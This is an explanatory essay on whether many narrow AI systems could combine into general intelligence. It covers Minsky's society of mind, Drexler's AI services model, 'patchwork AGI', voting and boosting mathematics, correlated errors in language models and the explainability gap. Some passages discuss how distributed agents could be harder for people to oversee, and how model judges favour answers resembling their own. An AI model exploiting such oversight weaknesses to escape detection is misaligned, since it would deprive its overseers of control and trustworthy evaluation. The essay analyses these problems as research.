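# Could many narrow AI systems combine into general intelligence, and could anyone explain the result?

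## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, transcribing speech or flagging suspicious card payments. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means the ability to do the wide range of cognitive tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Most writing about AGI describes a single machine with that ability. A smaller body of work considers whether many narrow systems could become general as a group by passing work to one another. If they could, a further question is whether the people responsible for the group could explain why it did what it did.

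The argument about this possibility has three claims.

1. Combination can yield general capability. Many narrow systems, joined in the right way, could do a range of tasks that none of them can do alone.
2. Combination widens the explainability gap, which is roughly the distance between what a system can do and what people can correctly explain about it.
3. Understanding the components may still scale. Someone who knew how each part works, and how the parts affect one another, might know enough to explain the whole.

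The second and third claims can both be true, since a thing can be harder to explain than any of its parts and still be explained with effort. But much depends on what "enough" means. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that the most useful abilities of language models, the systems behind chatbots, are exactly the ones that nobody can fully explain. It still defends research into how these models work, as a way to narrow the most dangerous blind spots. By that standard, knowledge of the parts could be enough to catch a serious fault even if most of the system's behaviour stayed unexplained.

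### Where the idea comes from

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky set out an early version of the argument in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977). He was then developing a theory with Seymour Papert in which the mind is an organised society of communicating "agents", each of them very simple. He gave the full statement in his book *The Society of Mind*, writing in the prologue that "you can build a mind from many little parts, each mindless by itself." His first example is picking up a cup of tea. Some agents grip the cup, others keep it level, and others move it towards the lips, but none of them takes the others' purposes into account. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* compares each agent to a subroutine, a short piece of a computer program.

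Minsky also argued that a list of parts explains little. *Components and Connections*, a section of the same book, describes an imaginary agent called Builder, which stacks toy blocks. Builder relies on Get and Put, and Get relies on agents that find a block, move the hand and grasp. One must know which agents rely on which, not just their names, to predict what Builder does. Minsky therefore says that understanding any large, complex thing requires three kinds of knowledge: how each part works, how each part interacts with those connected to it, and how all the local interactions add up to what an outsider sees. For the brain, he expected the third to be the hardest.

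So the third claim in the argument is about as old as the first. The second is there too, in an early form. Minsky apologised in the prologue because his explanations seldom ran in straight lines. He attributed this to the mind itself, since much of its power seemed to him to come from the messy ways its agents cross-connect. He later added, in remarks reproduced in Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*, that no part of the brain could know what was going on in all the others because there is too much of it.

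Minsky was explaining minds that already exist. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied the idea to AI systems that companies might build and sell. He proposed that general capability could take the form of a large collection of task-focused services, including one that develops new services. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that this abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated.

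In 2025 people who worry about supervision took up the idea. Mohammed Gharbawi, who works on financial technology at the Bank of England, wrote *The gathering swarm* for financial regulators on the bank's staff blog. He suggested that agents specialised in narrow tasks might together give rise to general intelligence from the bottom up. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) named the idea "patchwork AGI", meaning general intelligence that appears first in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

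### Systems, models and agents

IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* acknowledges that there is no academic consensus on what would qualify as AGI, and the differences between definitions matter for the first claim. Tomašev and colleagues define it as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Gharbawi defines it as the ability to understand, learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks, at or above human level. A large enough collection of narrow systems might meet the first definition by including a system for every routine task. It would struggle to meet the second, because it would have nothing for a task it didn't already cover. The definition above is closer to the second, harder one because it includes the words "including unfamiliar ones".

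A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training sets those values by having the network repeatedly predict text from an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can answer questions, translate, summarise and write computer code. An agent, in current usage, is a larger system that contains a language model, and it shares almost nothing with Minsky's agents except the name. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the agent's reasoning engine. The agent also has memory, software tools and a loop in which it acts, observes the result and acts again. For example, a coding assistant is an agent if it reads a company's files, edits several of them, runs the program and then fixes what broke.

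A combined system is any arrangement of several AI systems whose joint output someone uses. Each of those AI systems is a component, and the channel components use to pass information to each other is an interface.

### Four ways to combine AI systems

In a voting ensemble, all the components attempt the same task and a simple rule merges their answers. The standard example is the random forest, which a bank might use to screen card payments. Its components are decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the payment (was it made abroad? is it larger than usual?). At each branching point, as the blog post *Micro Intelligence* describes, the training procedure lets a tree choose from only a random subset of the available facts, so the trees come out different. If f₁ to f_N are the trees and x is a payment, the forest's verdict is

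F(x) = mode{f₁(x), f₂(x), …, f_N(x)},

that is, whichever answer the most trees give. Where the answer is a number, the forest takes the average.

Under a division of labour, the components do different parts of a task. A coordinator splits the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Someone who wants a short video can ask ChatGPT for a script, give the script to a program that reads aloud, and get the pictures from Midjourney, an image generator. The forum post *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* compared this approach with a single network trained on whole videos. It predicted that the single network would produce garbled nonsense, partly because examples that combine script, speech and image are scarcer than examples of each alone. Single models that generate video with speech have since appeared, so the prediction has held up less well, though the example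 still illustrates the division of labour. The coordinator in this example is a person, but it can be another agent. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a financial report in which one agent sends a second to search for filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run the calculations, then writes up the result.

A market needs no coordinator. Each agent buys, sells or bids for its own reasons, and prices carry information between them. For example, trading programs on a stock exchange each adjust to the market and together help set a price, though none of them is assigned to set it. Tomašev and colleagues extend this idea to agents that could buy skills they lack from other agents.

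The last arrangement sits inside a single network. Many chatbots use a design called a mixture of experts, in which a small "router" sends each fragment of text to a few of many sub-networks. Developers train the router and the sub-networks together. No one assigns each sub-network a task, and the modules exchange long lists of numbers whose meaning formed during training, whereas the video-maker's interface is a script that anyone can read. It is debatable whether such modules count as "AI systems", since most could do nothing useful on their own, but they belong in the comparison because they show how parts can combine when people design neither the division of the work nor the language the parts use.

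### Explaining an output, a mechanism and a system

Researchers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. When Zhu and colleagues separate them, they define interpretability as a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision or the logic of a model, and explainability as the techniques that make this possible. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), drawing on earlier work, instead calls a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a skilled user to follow without an explanation, and explainable if its outputs come with one.

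Being able to inspect something is also different from understanding it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) illustrates this with decision trees of different sizes. A reader can inspect every question in a tree, whether it has five or fifty thousand, but can understand the tree only if they can take in the whole of it. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the extreme case. In principle, one could convert any neural network into a huge decision tree made only of "if" statements, which would be readable but not understandable.

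Explanations also differ in how much they have to cover. Someone who is refused a loan wants to know why that application failed, and the answer may be short, such as that the stated income was too low. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows mathematically that explanations of single outputs can be much simpler than explanations of a model's general behaviour and still be accurate within a limited range.

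An engineer might ask instead how the scoring model turns an income and a payment history into a score. Answering that requires describing a mechanism, and a plausible description can mislead. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer, across the relevant range of inputs. Suppose one pupil has memorised that six sevens are forty-two and another adds up six sevens. They give the same answer, so an account of the second pupil's method would be behaviourally faithful to the first pupil but would get the first pupil's method wrong. From here on, "faithful" alone will mean the stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness.

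Suppose the lender uses three AI systems. One reads the applicant's documents, one computes the score and one writes the letter. The reader correctly extracts a monthly income, and the scorer, which is designed for annual figures, correctly computes a very poor score. An engineer could have a faithful explanation of each component and still miss the reason for the refusal, which is the mismatch between the reader's output and the scorer's input. A system-level explanation is an account of why the combined system did what it did, and it has to include facts like this one. One person can find these facts in a small system, but may not be able to in a large one. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) describes the big social media platforms, with their layers of human moderation, design choices and ranking algorithms, as having "so many parts as to defy understanding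 by any individual inquirer."

The term "explainability gap" has no settled definition. TechRepublic's *Why is machine learning so hard to explain?* uses it for a communication problem, in which business managers do not understand the technology that data scientists want them to pay for. The practitioner's guide *Explainability* uses it for a compliance problem with two parts, failing to give affected people the explanations that the law requires and being unable to detect errors and bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes three gaps under other names. The first is between the expertise of AI scientists and that of users, the second is between the explanations given and what the model really does inside, and the third is between statistical correlation and cause.

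From here on, the explainability gap means the distance between what a system can do and what its overseers can correctly explain about why it does it. This is close to a meaning on the OECD's AI policy site, where *What explainable AI is, why it matters* presents explainable AI as a bridge between AI's performance and people's need to understand its behaviour. "Distance" is a loose metaphor, because capability and understanding share no unit. One awkward consequence of the definition is that the gap widens whenever a system becomes more capable and its overseers learn nothing new, even if the system is no harder to explain than before. Anyone defending the second claim therefore has to show that combining systems itself makes explanation harder, and that the gap has not grown simply because the system can do more.

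### Two ambiguities

Much of the disagreement about these claims is over whether a language model counts as narrow. The reference publisher EBSCO lists generating text, along with playing chess, as a specific task that narrow AI can do. An opinion piece from Mind Matters (2025) calls language models "wide" instead, and says their breadth is only an effect of scale that brings them no closer to general intelligence. Zhu and colleagues draw the boundary between older systems built for one task and models that learn broad representations. Tomašev and colleagues avoid the question by writing of "sub-AGI" agents. They call AI skills patchy, because the same model may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one.

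The definition of "narrow" at the start excludes language models, because they do far more than a small family of tasks. But most of the systems that people combine today are agents built on language models, so experiments on them mainly show what happens when already broad components work together. They are weak evidence that narrow components could combine into something general. Counting language models as narrow would make these experiments stronger evidence for the first claim, but it would also make that claim much less surprising.

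A component can also have a narrow job but broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, a bounded task that a system would do better if it knew psychology, history and chemistry. Similarly, an agent whose only job is to extract figures from company filings may use a model that could also write a sonnet. In that case, the agent is narrow only because of its assignment, which someone could quickly change.

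The other ambiguity is whether the second claim means that the combined system is harder to explain than its own parts or than a single model of equal ability. The whole is nearly always harder to explain than its parts, as five hundred voting trees are harder to follow than one, but this shows very little because the parts cannot do what the whole does. The comparison with a single model is more demanding. If the components communicate in plain language, the combined system may be easier to explain than the single model, because an overseer can read what passes between them.

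Drexler makes the comparison in roughly this second way, against a single opaque agent that modifies itself. He argues that developers of a system with many components can control which resources and communication channels each component has, and so keep the system's functions transparent even if every component is opaque inside. Gharbawi also compares against a centralised system but reaches nearly the opposite verdict. He argues that intelligence spread over many agents would be harder to detect and oversee, and that possibly no single component would be responsible for a given outcome. The two have different arrangements in mind, since engineers direct the development of Drexler's services, whereas Gharbawi's agents meet on networks that no one designed as a whole.

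## Can many weak systems doing the same task make a strong one?

The simplest way to combine AI systems is to give them all the same task and let them vote. There is a short proof that, under certain conditions, the vote of many mediocre systems is almost always correct, but those conditions are hard to meet.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each voter is right with probability p, and the voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't affect the chance of another's. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

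For an odd number of voters n, the chance of a correct majority is

P(n) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from (n+1)/2 to n,

where C(n, j) counts the ways to choose which j voters are right. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is 98%. Voters who barely beat a coin need far larger numbers. If each is right 51% of the time, 101 of them reach only about 58%.

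By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when p is below one half. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority vote of 101 about 2%, so the best jury would be a single voter. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters already have, and someone who doesn't know whether p is above or below one half can't tell whether adding voters will help.

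### Boosting: making voters that differ

Condorcet assumed that voters were independent, but independent AI components are hard to get. Copies of one learning program, trained on the same examples, tend to make the same mistakes. Boosting methods avoid this by training each new component on the cases that earlier components got wrong.

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant posed a theoretical question about learning algorithms, which take labelled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and return a rule for labelling new ones. They asked whether a weak learner, whose rules are only slightly better than guessing, could be turned into a strong one, whose rules are as accurate as anyone likes. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) proved that it could. Kearns had already discredited the obvious approach of running the weak learner many times and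 taking a majority vote, in which nothing forces the runs to differ.

Schapire's method forces them to, using three rules.

1. Train the weak learner on ordinary examples. Call the result rule A.
2. Assemble a new sample in which A is right on half the examples and wrong on the other half. A is now no better than a coin, so a rule that beats a coin here must contain something that A lacks. Call it rule B.
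3. Assemble a sample made up only of examples on which A and B disagree, and train rule C on that.

The combined rule gives the answer that A and B share, or C's answer if A and B differ, which is a majority vote. If each rule errs at a rate of at most α on its own sample, the combination errs at a rate of at most 3α² − 2α³ on the original examples. For α = 0.4 this bound is 0.352, the same as the error of the three independent voters above, so the resampling guarantees at least the accuracy that independence would have given.

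The trio can then serve as a single rule in a larger trio, and so on. The guaranteed error falls from 40% to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10%, 2.8% and 0.24%. Six rounds need up to 3⁶ = 729 weak rules.

The practical version is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) explains the idea with a spam filter. It is hard to write one accurate rule for spam but easy to think of rough ones, such as "if the email contains 'buy now', call it spam". AdaBoost collects rough rules as follows.

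1. Give each of the m training emails the same weight, 1/m.
2. Train the weak learner on the weighted emails to get a rule h. Add up the weights of the emails it mislabels, and call the total ε.
3. Give the rule a voting weight of α = ½ ln((1−ε)/ε). An accurate rule gets a large vote, and a rule no better than a coin gets none.
4. Multiply the weight of every mislabelled email by e^α and of every correctly labelled one by e^−α, then rescale so that the weights again add up to 1.
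5. Return to step 2. After T rounds, label new emails by a weighted vote of all T rules.

Suppose there are ten emails and the first rule mislabels three. Then ε = 0.3 and α is about 0.42. After rescaling, the weight of each mislabelled email rises from 1/10 to 1/6, and the weight of each of the other seven falls to 1/14. The three mislabelled emails now carry half the total weight. As in Schapire's original method, the old rule does no better than chance on the new sample, so the learner has to find a different one.

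Freund and Schapire also proved how fast the errors shrink. Let γ be the edge, meaning the amount by which each rule beats a coin, so that ε is at most ½ − γ in every round. Then the combined rule mislabels at most a fraction

exp(−2γ²T)

of the training emails. With an edge of 0.1, each rule is right on 60% of the weighted sample. Getting the bound down to 1% requires T = ln(100)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 230 rounds. With an edge of 0.01 it takes about 23,000, because the edge enters as a square.

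The bound covers only the emails used in training. In *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1999) summarise early experiments in which boosting sometimes kept improving on new cases long after it had stopped making mistakes on the training cases. They add that boosting can fail when there is too little data or the rules are "too weak", and that it seems especially vulnerable to noisy data.

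Boosting is real evidence about narrow components, which most of the experiments with language models are not. A rule that looks for one phrase is about as narrow as an AI component can be. And the combination can do something that none of its parts can. Suppose thieves who steal card numbers favour payments between £50 and £100. No rule with a single cut-off can pick out that band. But three such rules can do it by majority: one flags everything above £50, one flags everything below £100, and one flags only payments above a million pounds, which in practice means nothing. A payment of £70 gets two votes out of three. A payment of £30 or £300 gets one. (A weighted vote of 230 such rules is also much harder to read than one rule, which matters for the second claim.)

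### What the edge condition demands

An edge of 0.1 is harder to keep than it sounds, because the weak learner has to keep it on every sample the algorithm gives it, and the algorithm builds those samples from earlier failures. A rule that is right about 60% of ordinary email is easy to find. But by the fiftieth round, most of the weight may be on unusual messages, such as a friend's joke about buying now or a scam that reads exactly like an invoice. The learner still needs a rule that is right about 60% of those, by weight.

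Schapire writes that it will be enough to find an algorithm that is right on, say, 51% of cases "(for all distributions)", meaning however the examples are selected or weighted. Doing slightly better than chance on typical cases alone is not enough. Kearns and Valiant had found a class of problems that a program can learn weakly but not strongly when its examples always come from one fixed, uniform distribution.

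Schapire uses John von Neumann's minmax theorem, from game theory, to clarify what boosting requires. Suppose that for every possible weighting of the training examples, some available rule beats random guessing by at least γ. Then there is one fixed weighted vote of those rules that gets every training example right. If γ = 0.1, at least 60% of the voting weight falls on the right answer for each example. AdaBoost searches for such a vote, which the available rules already make possible.

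The condition fails if every available rule mislabels the same email, because no rule does better than chance when all the weight is on that email. So although the theorem's learners are weak in accuracy, for every case they must be able to produce at least one rule that labels it correctly. A collection of narrow systems that all fail on the same case doesn't meet the condition, however many systems it contains.

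### When components make the same mistakes

AdaBoost builds its components to differ. A company that combines language models usually takes the models on offer and hopes that they do.

Suppose 101 models answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each is right 90% of the time on the easy four-fifths of the list and 30% of the time on the hard fifth, where something about the wording misleads them. Each model therefore scores 78%. The majority gets practically every easy question right and practically every hard one wrong, so it scores 80%, only two percentage points more than a single model. If the same models had made their mistakes independently across the whole list, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

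Statisticians summarise the loss with a number of effective votes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two votes, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If a single vote has variance σ², the average of n votes has variance σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

At ρ = 0.3, 100 votes are worth 100/30.7, or about 3 independent ones. Even a million votes at that correlation are worth only about 3, because m can never exceed 1/ρ.

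The formula gives the exact spread of an average but only a rough estimate of how often a majority is right. In the invented example, ρ is about 0.34, so the 101 models are equivalent to about 3 independent voters. A majority of three independent voters who are each right 78% of the time would be right 88% of the time, but the majority of the 101 models is right only 80% of the time. When errors are concentrated on particular questions, the effective number of votes can still overstate the majority's accuracy.

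Real language models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and those of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

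Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those shared origins. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

These percentages describe which wrong answers two models choose when both err. ρ also depends on how often they err on the same question, so the percentages can't be used as ρ in the formula. They still matter for voting, because the spread of wrong votes affects which answer wins. With ten options, the right answer can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered over the other nine, but it can lose if they gather on one.

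The comparison with random guessing may also exaggerate the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would tend to choose them too. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that answer correctly will count as sharing an error, which would affect the best models most. I would not expect either effect to explain the whole gap between 42% and 13%, but both could explain part of it.

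Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by luck alone, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that could remain:

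κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

One measure of the similarity between models' mistakes is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as the models become interchangeable. It also accounts for how confident each model was in each option. By this measure, the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable.

Replacing the vote with a judge doesn't avoid the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own. A large Qwen model from Alibaba marked a small Qwen model's answers right 71% of the time and those of a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. But the Llama model scored ten points higher than the small Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers.

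Both papers tested models that their makers have since replaced, and if the trend has held, models' errors overlap more now. The tested models were also all broad. Narrow systems trained on different data for different purposes might share fewer mistakes, though systems that do the same task often learn it from the same data.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has nonetheless had one major success with language models. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve a puzzle that needs more than a million correct moves in a row.

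The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which for 20 disks is 1,048,575. A model that errs once in a thousand moves will almost certainly make a mistake in a run of that length. In tests earlier in 2025, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

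Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate task. An ordinary program gave a language model the current position, the previous move and a set of instructions, and asked for one move and the resulting position. It then passed that position to a fresh call, which received none of the earlier history. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. The method combines a division of labour across moves with a voting ensemble within each move.

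The program keeps asking the model for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, so the number of votes varies. It throws away any response that is too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that such responses usually come from faulty reasoning.

The chance that the right answer wins has a neat formula when there are two possible answers and the votes are independent. Let each vote be right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number r of right votes and r − k wrong ones, so its probability is pʳ(1−p)ʳ⁻ᵏ. Now reverse every vote in it. The mirror-image sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is (1−p)ʳpʳ⁻ᵏ. Dividing one by the other gives (p/(1−p))ᵏ, whatever r is. Every way of winning is therefore more likely than its mirror image by the same factor,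 and since one side must eventually get k ahead,

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ).

A run is perfect only if the right answer wins at every step, so the chance of a perfect run of s steps is the chance that the right answer wins at a single step, raised to the power s. Suppose the model has a 99% chance of being right at each of the 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Expected wrong decisions in the run | Chance of a perfect run |
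|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | about 1.1 | about 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | about 0.01 | about 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, and at this accuracy a lead of four takes only slightly more than four votes per step on average. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting. The steps must be small, because if each call has to produce many moves, two calls rarely produce the same correct list, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the length of the list.

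GPT-4.1 mini got far fewer than one in a hundred moves wrong, so Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes. The run finished with no wrong moves.

Despite the concern raised in the previous section, voting worked even though all of the voters were copies of one model, because most of the errors were slips. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. Voting can correct slips of that kind, but not a shared misconception like the one caused by the misleading wording in the invented example.

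But the errors were not perfectly independent. When the researchers counted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding those answers removed some of these shared errors. One step took 18 rounds of voting before the correct move, shifting disk 2, won. Some responses had mistaken the bottom disk of a stack for the top one and proposed moving disk 13. If that mistake had been more common than the correct answer, requiring a bigger lead would have made failure more certain, as it does for Condorcet's 40% voters, and one such step would have made the whole run fail.

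Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps themselves and gave the model the complete strategy: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Anyone who follows those two instructions solves the puzzle. The researchers distinguish insight, working out how to do a task, from execution, and say they tested execution. They also acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle.

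A smaller experiment in the paper made a start on the harder problem of building a system that divides up its own work. Copies of the same model proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, and other copies voted on the proposals and on the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. However, the ways to break up a multiplication are well known and had probably appeared many times in the model's training data. The paper's larger claim, that today's models already have nearly all the raw intelligence needed for superintelligent systems, goes well beyond what either experiment showed. The components were also narrow only because they were assigned narrow tasks.

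### What a vote cannot add

A vote can only choose among the answers that the components give. If no component ever gives the right answer, p is zero, and even a million voters will not produce it. For example, a hundred people who can't read Hungarian can't translate a Hungarian letter by majority vote.

How accurate each voter must be depends on how the wrong answers are spread. With two options, each voter has to be right more than half the time. With many options, being right 20% of the time can be enough, provided the other 80% of the votes are scattered across different wrong answers. The overlap that Kim and colleagues measured makes such scatter less likely for language models. With a reliable way to check answers, the voters could be much less accurate, since the right answer would have to turn up only once, but the checker would need the skill to recognize it.

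Voting therefore makes a system more reliable at a task that its components can already partly do. That helps the first claim, but only to a limited extent. Long tasks need reliability, and Meyerson and colleagues found an inexpensive way to get it when someone can cut the task into small enough pieces. Boosting goes somewhat further, since its combined rule can draw distinctions that no component draws, but that rule still answers the same question as its components. A spam filter made of 729 rules may be superb at spotting spam, but translating foreign emails would require a component that can translate.

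## Can systems with different narrow skills add up to general intelligence?

A spam filter joined to a translation program can screen foreign emails, which neither could do alone. Drexler's 2019 report and the patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues both hold that enough narrow skills, properly connected, could amount to general intelligence. This is easy to accept for tasks that somebody has prepared for, but much harder to defend for other tasks.

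### Drexler's map of tasks

The basic unit of Drexler's model is the service. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report, defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. For example, a program that translates a page or proposes a move in Go is a service.

Drexler argues for specialised AI services by comparing them to human organisations. A chemical company employs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and customer service staff. They can train at the same time, because an accountant needs hardly any chemistry, and they can mostly work separately. Somebody has to coordinate them, but that job overlaps only a little with theirs. Drexler thinks machines will divide knowledge for the same reasons, and that a single opaque system doing all this work would have to reproduce the divisions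 inside itself, where nobody could see them. He also cites a 2017 translation system, built as a mixture of experts, in which thousands of small networks came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning.

Drexler illustrates how specialists could form a general system by imagining a space in which every task is a point and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services cover larger regions, and the uncovered regions contain tasks that no service can do yet.

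Drexler suggests that engineers could build this map as well as imagine it. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as lists of numbers, or vectors, arranged so that similar things have similar vectors. A system could give every task and every service a vector, then send each task to the service whose vector points most nearly in the same direction. A common measure of this is the cosine similarity,

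cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose each vector has only three entries, for Spanish, images and medicine. (Real vectors can have thousands, and the entries seldom have such tidy meanings.) The task of describing a chest X-ray in Spanish is (1, 1, 1). A Spanish translation service, (1, 0, 0), scores 1/√3, or 0.58. A service that reads X-rays, (0, 1, 1), scores 2/√6, or 0.82, so it gets the task. Drexler cites an algorithm that can find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. But the X-ray service writes only in English, so the task needs both services, one after the other, and finding the nearest tile doesn't reveal that.

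### Filling the gaps

The tasks that no existing system can do matter most, because general intelligence includes the ability to do unfamiliar tasks. Drexler proposes to handle them with services that make other services. When no existing service can do a task, a system that trains new models builds one for it. The first use is slow and expensive because training requires data and computing power, but later uses are not. If the task is too unusual for that system, AI services that do AI research search for new designs, training methods and datasets. Drexler expects these research services to delegate to narrower ones, such as a service that recommends designs and another that selects algorithms. In his view, a collection that can extend itself in this way is already general AI. It differs from the usual idea of general AI mainly because it need not be a single agent.

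If this works, a set of narrow systems could meet even the harder definition of AGI. But the argument is weakest here, because training a new service requires examples of the task, or at least a way to score attempts. In the comments under Shah's summary, Wei Dai gave the difficult case of a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past technologies to learn from, and the next one may not resemble them. Dai argued that narrow AI would easily miss the new consequences, while a general-purpose reasoner able to spot them could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how anyone would build such a service. He reads Drexler's model as projecting from past progress that people will keep automating more complex tasks, one domain at a time.

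That projection may well be right about recurring tasks, but it gives little reason to expect success on a task that arises only once, has no examples and must be done immediately.

### What language models changed

Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. In 2019 he argued that combining many abilities in one system would make it forbiddingly complex. In 2023 he acknowledged that a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought language models had weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively.

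He kept the idea of focused services but changed his account of where they come from. In the revised account, developers specialise a general model through further training or simply instructions. He also expected the most versatile services to work out what people want and to coordinate other models.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after the report, treats the change as more serious. (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's name for his model.) The post still accepts many parts of the model but criticises the report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had left the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post went further, writing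 that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

Although the world now has plenty of AI services like the ones Drexler described, many of them owe their breadth to a general model.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues begin with agents that already have some breadth but differ in what they do well. Two agents with the same model can differ because each has its own scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and guides its steps. For example, scaffolding for contract law might include legal reference material and make the model check every clause in turn. That would improve its work on contracts but might make it worse at planning a holiday.

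Agents with different strengths could do more as a group. An agent could pass a task to whichever agent had the best skills or the right tools for it. If no agent was good enough, several could split the task, restate it or work on it together. A group can also get around the limits of a single model, such as how much text it can take in at once.

Combining narrow systems depends on communication between them. Two existing standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, give agents common ways to connect to tools and to each other. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of such standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents' own skills. On this view, many of the abilities a general system needs could exist before anyone connects them.

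They expect cost to drive the process. Frontier models, the most capable available, are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. Suppose a frontier model costs £1 per task, while a specialist costs 2p and succeeds nine times out of ten. A company that tries the specialist first and sends only the failures to the frontier model pays an average of 12p per task, provided it has a cheap way to spot the failures. That is a strong reason to build a network of specialists. But the network still includes the frontier model for tasks the specialist fails, so the saving doesn't show that specialists could manage without a generalist.

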